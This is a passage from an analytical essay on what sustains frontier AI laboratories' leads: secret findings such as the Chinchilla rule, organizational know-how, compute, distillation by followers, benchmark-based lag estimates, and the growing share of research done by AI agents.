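where a token is a word or part of a word. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers, again including Amodei, published measurements which implied that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, learned from about 300 billion tokens.

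On 29 March 2022 DeepMind researchers published a correction, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model that demonstrated it. They found that parameters and training text should grow equally, by 3.2 times each for ten times the compute, with about 20 tokens per parameter. With GPT-3's compute, the best choice would have been about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. That model would have performed better than GPT-3 and, with less than a third as many parameters, been much cheaper to run.

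DeepMind trained over 400 models to establish the Chinchilla scaling rule, that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. A rival could learn the rule from one sentence and apply it with existing software and more text. Any lead it gave therefore depended almost entirely on rivals not knowing it.

Buck Shlegeris and Anders assert in *How useful is the information you get* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it. The post appeared in May 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that Shlegeris runs, and gives no dates or evidence for the claim. OpenAI presumably didn't know the rule when it trained GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020, so the rule was secret for at most 22 months.

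Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. If they took the rule with them, OpenAI had known it for at least 15 months when DeepMind published it. If they worked it out or heard about it later, Anthropic had known it for less than 15 months. A reasonable guess is that both companies knew the rule about a year before DeepMind published it, though the evidence is also consistent with a few months.

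If Shlegeris is right, the rule can't have given either company much of a lead over the other, but it helped both against companies that didn't know it. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, built on the published rule. One of them, with only 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests. Meta had a strong model based on the rule 11 months after the rule was published, though it may not have been trying to get one sooner.

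### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. To train one, a laboratory gives a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. The model makes many attempts, and the laboratory adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Amodei told Collison that reasoning models involved nothing more than this.

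The general idea was old, and DeepMind had used it in 2016 to beat a world champion at the board game Go. What most laboratories lacked was evidence of how well it would work on language models. The main events were:

- November 2023: by this time OpenAI had a project known as Q*, which Buck and Anders treat as the origin of its first reasoning model.
- February 2024: the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on training a mathematics model with its own version of reinforcement learning.
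- September 2024: OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. It did not publish the recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.
- November 2024: DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model.
- December 2024: Google released an experimental one.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released the weights of its full model, R1, with a report on the method that also described approaches that had failed.
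- February 2025: Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model that could reason at length.

OpenAI therefore kept its results private for at least ten months. Rivals released their own versions two to five months after seeing o1, which makes 12 to 15 months in total. The Chinchilla rule probably stayed private for about as long.

The ten months probably depended on rivals not knowing there was anything to copy. Once OpenAI sold o1, anyone could see that the approach worked, and this seems to have been most of what the others needed. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it. At CFR, Amodei said that OpenAI had made this innovation first and that others, including Anthropic, had then made it too.

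A spy who had reported on Q* in November 2023 might have saved a rival most of a year, so the secret was valuable. But the rivals' models still came a few months after the news, even though these rivals were unusually well prepared. DeepSeek had already worked on reinforcement learning for mathematics, and some rivals may also have saved time by distillation. OpenAI itself took at least ten months to get from Q* to a product. At least some of that time must have gone into making the method work reliably on a large scale, which the spy's report would not have covered.

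Both examples are secrets that came out. Outsiders would not know about a finding that a laboratory has kept to itself since 2021, so a typical secret may last longer than a year. On the other hand, rivals may have rediscovered many minor findings within weeks without anyone writing about them.

### What a thief can do with an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term is broader than "algorithmic secrets" and includes practical implementations as well as ideas. An insight can be a trick that takes a few sentences to explain or a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Model weights, raw data and publicly known methods don't count. Their warning that leaks could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build therefore covers both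 secrets and know-how, and doesn't support one explanation of a lead over the other.

They list six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. Shelf life ends when a better technique replaces the insight or when someone else discovers it. The table applies the properties to the two secrets above and to a large training pipeline:

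| Property | Chinchilla rule | Reasoning method | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence | A few pages | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it | The planners of large runs | The teams that train and test the model | Many engineers |
| Medium: where it is | Memory and planning documents | Memory, documents and code | Code, records and engineers' skills |
| Observability from outside | Low | High for the idea, low for the details | Low |
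| Transferability to other models and chips | High | High | Low |
| Shelf life | Perhaps a year | 12 to 15 months | Years, if engineers keep updating it |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory can't assume that its most valuable insights are too large to carry away. This supports the view that some very valuable findings are short, but not that most are.

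Their conclusion is a judgment, which they illustrate with examples such as the attention mechanism. They did not try to estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do. They consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and their table lists only one under AI research. Such a group would know more about how thieves steal ideas than about how useful the ideas are in training.

They also point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. Other frontier laboratories could therefore gain the most from a frontier laboratory's secrets, because they already have the organizational capital to use them. Secrets may explain much of the gap between the leading laboratories, while know-how and computing power separate those laboratories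 from everyone else.

### The cost of keeping ideas apart

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defence, which means dividing the insights into groups and letting each employee see only the groups she needs. They describe five levels of security, meant to stop attackers ranging from a hobbyist with $1,000 to a state that spends up to a billion dollars on one operation. They illustrate the levels with a fictional Dr Chen, who works on training data at an AI laboratory. Another team has a secret training recipe, and Dr Chen wants to know how its efficiency depends on the mix of data so that her team can decide what to prioritize next.

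- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
- At level 1, the laboratory has good general security but no compartments, and she reads the recipe in the other team's files.
- At level 2, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary that answers her question.
- At level 3, compartments have code names and separate confidentiality agreements. She gets a summary without the recipe's techniques, and the system records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind.
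- At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve the transfer.
- At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two of them write the summary in a separate secure building, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a storage device.

The protection is large because fewer people know each secret. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret in a year, a secret that 1,000 people know has a 63 per cent chance of getting out that year, compared with 5 per cent for one that 50 people know.

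Compartments also protect an interdependent system better than they protect a single idea. A thief who breaks into one compartment can immediately use any short secrets in it. If the value is in how the parts fit together, he has to break into several compartments and then still work out how to combine the parts.

But the staff also have to make the parts fit together. Dr Chen's summary covers the question she asked, but not a problem that neither team has thought of. The best data mix and the best recipe depend on each other, so the two teams may miss combinations that they would have found by talking freely. Lambert advised laboratories to keep people who make interdependent decisions close together, and a wall would separate these two teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes the top level especially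 hard on them. The walls do least harm between parts that hardly depend on one another.

Aschenbrenner accepted that security might slow research by perhaps 10 per cent. He argued that the United States would still be better off if this prevented leaks, but that a single laboratory would lose ground to competitors that took fewer precautions. A 10 per cent slowdown sets a laboratory back about five weeks every year. Commercially, the precautions make sense only if leaks would otherwise bring its rivals more than five weeks closer each year. Secrets that last about a year might provide that much advantage if they are important or numerous. But no one seems to have measured how much compartmentalizing research slows a laboratory down.

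The experts disagreed about whether the strictest security measures were worthwhile, but most on both sides accepted that security was needed and that the costs were high.

Amodei said that Anthropic compartmentalizes information as intelligence agencies do. He thinks this works because the company is otherwise very open with its staff, who trust that it has a reason for keeping a secret. If so, compartmentalization depends on a relational contract. He also called good staff retention one of the most important protections, since people who stay have less reason to tell a competitor anything.

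### How much insiders know

Shlegeris has tried to measure the value of private information as a length of time. He imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know n months from now and a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information an employee normally gets. He guesses that the two would be equally useful to him for learning things that help AI go well if n were 2.5. He says he isn't very sure of the figure, but that it is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked.

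The 2.5 months is not an estimate of a laboratory's lead, because Shlegeris considers private information about safety the most important: how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how trustworthy particular people are. He ranks algorithms and architectures last, partly because most of what he knows about the risks doesn't depend on such details. A trick that made training a fifth cheaper would be worth almost nothing to him, though it would be very valuable to a rival laboratory.

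The estimate is also about a single well-connected outsider, who talks to company researchers all the time and occasionally hears what seem to be important leaks from some of them. Someone without his contacts would learn more from the job. Compartments within the company also limit what an employee learns, since he thinks a technical employee gains somewhat more than half of the knowledge that separates an outsider like him from the chief executive.

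His post does include a more direct opinion, that the companies don't have very many algorithmic secrets. His main evidence is that models with public weights aren't far behind the private ones, even though their makers have less compute and worse data. He adds that distillation probably helped these models, so the gap in algorithms is larger than the gap in performance. He names only a few secrets that mattered for safety, including the Chinchilla rule and the early work on reasoning, and suspects there are fewer now.

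He also thinks information spreads faster than it used to. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and worked on o1 in private for ten months. Companies now release most models soon after they finish testing them. He expects this trend to reverse if one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models quickly.

Several readers disagreed with parts of the post. One thought that Shlegeris underestimated the gap between public and private models, because developers of public models concentrate on programming and similar tasks and are further behind elsewhere. The reader also suspected that these developers were less careful to keep test questions out of their training data, which would inflate their scores. But the reader agreed that the companies with private models had little secret knowledge, and attributed their advantage mostly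 to computing power.

Another reader pointed out that inside information can mislead. Employees who are sure they have the secret to a capability may ignore outside research on it, as established companies have often dismissed start-ups they knew all about.

The objection most relevant to organizational capital is that people learn less from reading results than from running their own experiments. An employee can test an idea, see it fail, and ask a colleague who has tried something similar. The crystal ball would show Shlegeris what other people had learned by the end of the 2.5 months, but it wouldn't give him their hands-on experience.

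## Whether AI laboratories show lasting gaps

A lead needs explaining, whether by secrets or know-how, only if it lasts. In American manufacturing, most plants in the top fifth of their industry by productivity were still in the top fifth five years later. There are too few AI laboratories to repeat this analysis, and the best available evidence is a record of test scores that starts in 2023.

### Who has held first place

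Epoch AI combines the results of over 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most models have taken only some of the tests, and a plain average would favour those that took the easy ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together. In simplified form, it assumes that

score on a test = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

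where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With an invented slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above a test's difficulty would score 73 per cent, and a model 10 points below it would score 27 per cent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a 5-point gap equals roughly four months of progress.

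GPT-4 held first place for almost a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. (Epoch AI counts 352 days because it uses 29 February, the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name.) Another 16 models had taken first place by June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* makes the race sound more open than it was by describing a lead that changed hands 17 times. Going by Epoch AI's scores and release dates, about 12 of the 17 models came from OpenAI, and about half of the changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. First place passed between companies only about eight times. OpenAI held it for roughly four-fifths of the period, and the only other companies to hold it were Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

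OpenAI's 12 of the 17 records are hard to attribute to luck alone. If the three companies had had equal chances of setting each record, OpenAI would have set at least 12 about once in 500 tries. But it had more chances than the others because it released models more often, including "Pro" versions that use more computing power for each answer. GPT-5 Pro, for example, took first place from GPT-5 with a gain of half a point. A company that holds its improvements for one big release will set fewer records even if its research is just as good.

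Many of the margins are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead since 2024. Epoch AI periodically re-estimates every score, and a later table put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, though neither model had changed. The uncertainty range for both models was about 158 to 170. Epoch AI says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

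The ranking also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 in software engineering.

Anthropic has since taken a clearer lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That 5-point margin is ten times GPT-5 Pro's margin over GPT-5. Epoch AI changed its statistical method after Lee's comparison, but says the change moved scores by only about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues treat the score as a single data point, and one release can't show whether the lead will last.

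The order within the leading group is therefore unstable, although OpenAI was first more often than chance would suggest. The group is small and has stayed the same. Organizational capital could explain who is in the group better than who is first, because know-how that takes years to build can't rise and fall every seven weeks. Release dates and the choice of tests, however, can easily reorder companies that are a few points apart. Factories also showed lasting differences beneath a lot of yearly noise.

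Money and chips also accumulate slowly, so they could explain membership of the group equally well. Meta and xAI help separate the explanations, because both have had enormous computing power and neither has ever led the index. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 150 to Grok 4's 147. If those estimates are right, xAI got much less from its chips. But Epoch AI labels both estimates as speculative, and OpenAI may have used far more compute on experiments before the final run.

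### How far behind the others are

A follower's lag is the time between the release of its model and the first release, by anyone, of a model that scored at least as high. This table gives the lag for recent models from the main companies, calculated from Epoch AI's scores in mid-2026:

| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | First model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
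| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 1.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 3.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 |
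| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 2025, or earlier | 8.3 or more |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025, or earlier | 8.5 or more |

The three companies that have led the index are within weeks of one another, and the rest are four to nine months behind. But a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model. In February Google was two weeks behind. By mid-June Gemini 3.1 Pro was still Google's highest-scoring model in the index, and OpenAI's best model was 6 points ahead.

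Epoch AI researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson avoided this problem when they measured how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of them.

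The average lag was four months, or six when the open model's own score had to be higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, 8 points is a little over six months, so the stricter figure agrees better with the scores.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points, using data from January 2023 to October 2025. The change since then is too small to show that the leaders are increasing their lead, but it doesn't suggest that open models are catching up.

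Other measures give both shorter and longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are about seven months behind on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's scores put the same model 6.9 months behind.

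Edwards and Emberson think their figure may understate the real gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The developers of open models may have tuned them more aggressively to the public tests. Leading companies also leave some of their best models unreleased, so the index omits them. If the gap were twice as large on private tests, as some comparisons suggest, the lag would be about eight months.

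### Catching up costs less than leading

The time a follower needs is only part of what it takes to catch up. The other part is compute, and here followers often have a large advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the ordinary rate of progress at roughly a threefold saving in compute each year for a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's table lists estimates of training compute for some models, so one can compare an earlier model with a later one that scored about the same:

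| Earlier model | Compute (10^24 operations) | Later model | Compute (10^24 operations) | Time between | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 | 21 months | 1.9 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 27 | Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 | 9 months | 30 times |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 66 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 | 8.5 months | 15 times |

The calculation for the last row is

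saving per year = (66 / 9.7)^(12 / 8.5) ≈ 15

These rates are very uncertain. The compute figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are speculative, and other pairs would give other rates. The faster rates also come from unusually efficient followers. Still, savings of 15 or 30 times a year are far above the ordinary rate, and there are good reasons to expect followers to exceed it. A follower knows that the target is reachable, often knows which methods reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The leader may also have used more compute than it needed because it didn't yet know a more efficient method.

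Followers need less compute than leaders to reach the same level, whereas they would be expected to need more if laboratories' leads rested mainly on know-how that followers lacked. But followers also start later, so their savings reflect both their own skill and the progress of the whole field. Comparing two followers at nearly the same date makes it easier to separate the two. DeepSeek V3 scored 133.0 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored the same in April 2025 with 2.2 × 10^24. At the ordinary rate of progress, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 1.35 in the 100 days between them, and it actually fell by a factor of 1.5. By this measure, the two companies were about equally productive despite their very different histories.

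### Distillation

Followers can also learn directly from the leaders' products. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to prompts. Toner (2026) explained the technique in April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner leads a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

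Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The student model learned from the probability that the teacher model gave to each possible answer, so a rating of 90 per cent dog and 9 per cent wolf gave it more information than the label "dog". Today developers mostly have the teacher write answers and train the student on the text. Companies routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini ones.

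OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported that Chinese companies distil their models against the terms of service. Toner gives the figures from Anthropic's report, the most detailed of the three. Anthropic judged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its models. Anthropic was assessing its own competitors and would benefit from stricter rules against them.

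If 16 million interactions each produced 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words. Toner says developers train on several trillion words of text, so distilled answers would make up less than 1 per cent of it and couldn't replace it. But they could replace a lot of the expensive data that developers use in post-training. If a human expert needed an hour to write each answer, 16 million answers would be about a year's work for 8,000 people.

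Toner concludes that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, but can't be used to steal a whole one. She thinks it gives Chinese companies at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. She also points to innovation by Chinese engineers and to other kinds of theft. This is her informed judgment, since public evidence doesn't show how large the benefit from distillation is.

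Distillation shortens a follower's lag but also sets a minimum for it, because a student model can't learn from a teacher model before the teacher is available. If a company needs two weeks to collect the teacher's answers and three months to train, test and release its own model, it will be at least three and a half months behind on whatever it learned this way. That is close to the shortest lags of the Chinese companies. The minimum would rise if leading companies released their best models later, or only to selected customers.

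A company that distils must still acquire the ability to run large training jobs some other way. Distillation therefore replaces some of the leader's data and judgment about what a good answer looks like, but little of its engineering skill. Because of distillation, the measured lag also understates how far apart two companies would be if each had to work alone.

### DeepSeek and other newcomers

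DeepSeek seems to be a counterexample to the idea that a laboratory can get close to the frontier only with know-how held by people from the leading companies. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set it up in 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that a local team with nobody hired back from overseas had built its V2 model. In January 2025, about a year and a half after it started, DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7 on the index. OpenAI's o1 had been the first model to score that high, only a month earlier. xAI, which hired people from OpenAI and DeepMind, took about two years to get similarly close.

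The later models give a different picture. The table applies the measure of lag used above to each of DeepSeek's main releases:

| Model | Released | ECI | Compute (10^24 operations) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
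| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 9.7 | 8.5 or more |

R1 scored nearly 7 points higher than V3, equal to more than five months of progress at the frontier, with only about 6 per cent more compute. One would expect such a gain from a single powerful idea, here the reasoning method that OpenAI had kept private until it released o1. Once every laboratory had the idea, DeepSeek kept improving but fell steadily further behind. A newcomer could evidently get close to the frontier quickly when a new method had just become known, but had more trouble staying there.

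Lack of know-how is only one possible reason for the growing lag. American export controls limited the chips Chinese companies could buy, and DeepSeek's largest listed training run used about a seventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The company may also have chosen to release models less often, or to make them cheap to run instead of as capable as possible.

Its early success has several explanations that don't contradict the theory of organizational capital either:

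- High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls of 2022, and it used machine learning for trading. DeepSeek therefore inherited an organization that already knew how to run a large cluster.
- Like xAI, DeepSeek could start from the training methods and free software that other companies had already published.
- Anthropic has named DeepSeek as one of the companies that distilled its models, though this doesn't show how much R1 owed to distillation.
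- A company can recruit experienced people without hiring them from a frontier laboratory, since students work as interns at large technology companies and read the same papers.

Other Chinese companies are similarly ambiguous cases. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, did research at Google and Meta during his doctorate, and Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University. Alibaba had a large cloud-computing business before it trained language models. All three were ahead of DeepSeek on the index in mid-2026.

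The newcomers are good evidence that experience at a leading laboratory isn't necessary to get within about half a year of the frontier. They are weaker evidence that it isn't necessary for closing the rest of the gap. Anthropic is the only company founded since 2020 that has led the index, and it began with a team from OpenAI. One case can't show that the team was the reason Anthropic led, especially since Anthropic also started about two years before DeepSeek and xAI.

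### Accounting for a four-month lead

Economists account for a productivity gap by subtracting the inputs they can measure and looking at what is left. The same can be done for a lead in time. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the leader is t years ahead, then

total advantage = g^t

remainder = g^t / (leader's compute / follower's compute)

Suppose that effective compute keeps growing fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier estimate. A four-month lead then equals a factor of about 2.5 in effective compute (15^(1/3)). If the leader has twice as much computing power, a factor of about 1.2 is left for data, secrets and organization together to explain. With thirtyfold growth, the same lead equals a factor of about 3.1, and a factor of about 1.6 is left.

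Some of these inputs now have newer estimates. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If laboratories' training compute now grows at that pace and algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows only 7.5-fold a year. The table shows the remainder for both of the lags that Edwards and Emberson measured, assuming again that the leader has twice the compute:

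| Growth in effective compute per year | Four-month lead | Remainder | Six-month lead | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 15-fold | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 30-fold | 3.1 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

In the first row, a four-month lead leaves nothing for organization to explain, while in the last row a six-month lead leaves a factor larger than the 1.9 that separates good and bad American factories. The true growth rate could be higher or lower than the one in the middle row, because the threefold estimate for algorithms ends in 2023 and laboratories may be increasing their training compute faster than the world is adding chips.

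The assumption that the leader has twice the compute is even less certain, because companies rarely publish how much they have. The best figures are for countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7. With fifteenfold growth, that ratio alone would put Chinese companies almost nine months behind:

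ln 7.2 / ln 15 = 0.73 years

The Chinese models in the first table of lags were 5 to about 8.5 months behind. At a lag of six months the remainder is 3.9 / 7.2, or about 0.5, which would make the Chinese companies roughly twice as productive as the American ones. This figure probably reflects what followers gain from published methods and distillation, though the Chinese companies may be very efficient. The national shares are also a poor guide to how much computing power any one laboratory has, because they include capacity that serves customers or belongs to other companies and leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad.

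Even when the remainder is greater than 1, it can't be read as organizational capital, because it is a residual like total factor productivity and also includes better data, secrets, luck and every error in the other numbers. Those errors are large. GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months on one index and 6.9 on the other, which gives a remainder of 1.1 or 2.4 with fifteenfold growth and twice the compute.

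The calculation can also subtract some of the effect of organizational capital by counting it as compute. Suppose that two companies own the same chips, but one company's engineers keep them busy 90 per cent of the time and the other's only 60 per cent. The first company's training runs can use 1.5 times as many operations. This factor will be part of the remainder if compute is measured in chips, but part of compute if it is measured in operations. A well-run company may also find it easier to raise money for more chips.

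The formula also assumes that capability comes from one quantity that grows smoothly. OpenAI published figures in late 2026 that cast doubt on this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing laboratories by the perplexity of their models after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

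The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time, apart from GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. If so, a rival that matched OpenAI's pretraining in 2025 could still have been far behind. Progress in pretraining resumed with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has an internal model that is further ahead still.

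A common measure of this kind would let economists compare how much laboratories get from the same pretraining compute, which the ECI can't do. But laboratories split text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the result. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

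## When AI systems hold the know-how

AI agents now do much of the daily work of research at frontier laboratories. An agent is a model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes a task. Its knowledge of how a laboratory works comes from its weights or from text that someone gives it, and a thief can copy both exactly. Know-how that used to require a whole team may therefore be turning into files. But agents also help build the models that will replace them, which could widen the leading laboratories' advantage.

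### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The 80 per cent figure probably understates Claude's share, because the count misses some of the lines it wrote.

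In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its research Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to do the rating.

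The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. But a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

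All these figures come from the companies themselves. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence is too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

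METR has since spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain.

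METR also pointed out that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast, because its progress also depends on chips and on work that agents don't speed up.

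### Where agents still need people

Agents do best when someone has already decided what counts as success. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training runs.

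Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it preferred models' suggestions about 20 per cent of the time. Such models would be useful advisers to researchers but poor replacements for them, because they would improve on many bad decisions but make most of the good ones worse.

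In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which agents running on Claude carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 per cent of that gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

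OpenAI's figures from November show that agents still need help with engineering too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a trained model. Inference software has to fit a company's chips and the rest of its code, so a laboratory's engineers may have the most unwritten knowledge in this area.

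### Why know-how may become easier to copy

The argument that automation makes know-how easier to copy has these premises:

1. An agent knows nothing about a laboratory beyond its training and the text it receives.
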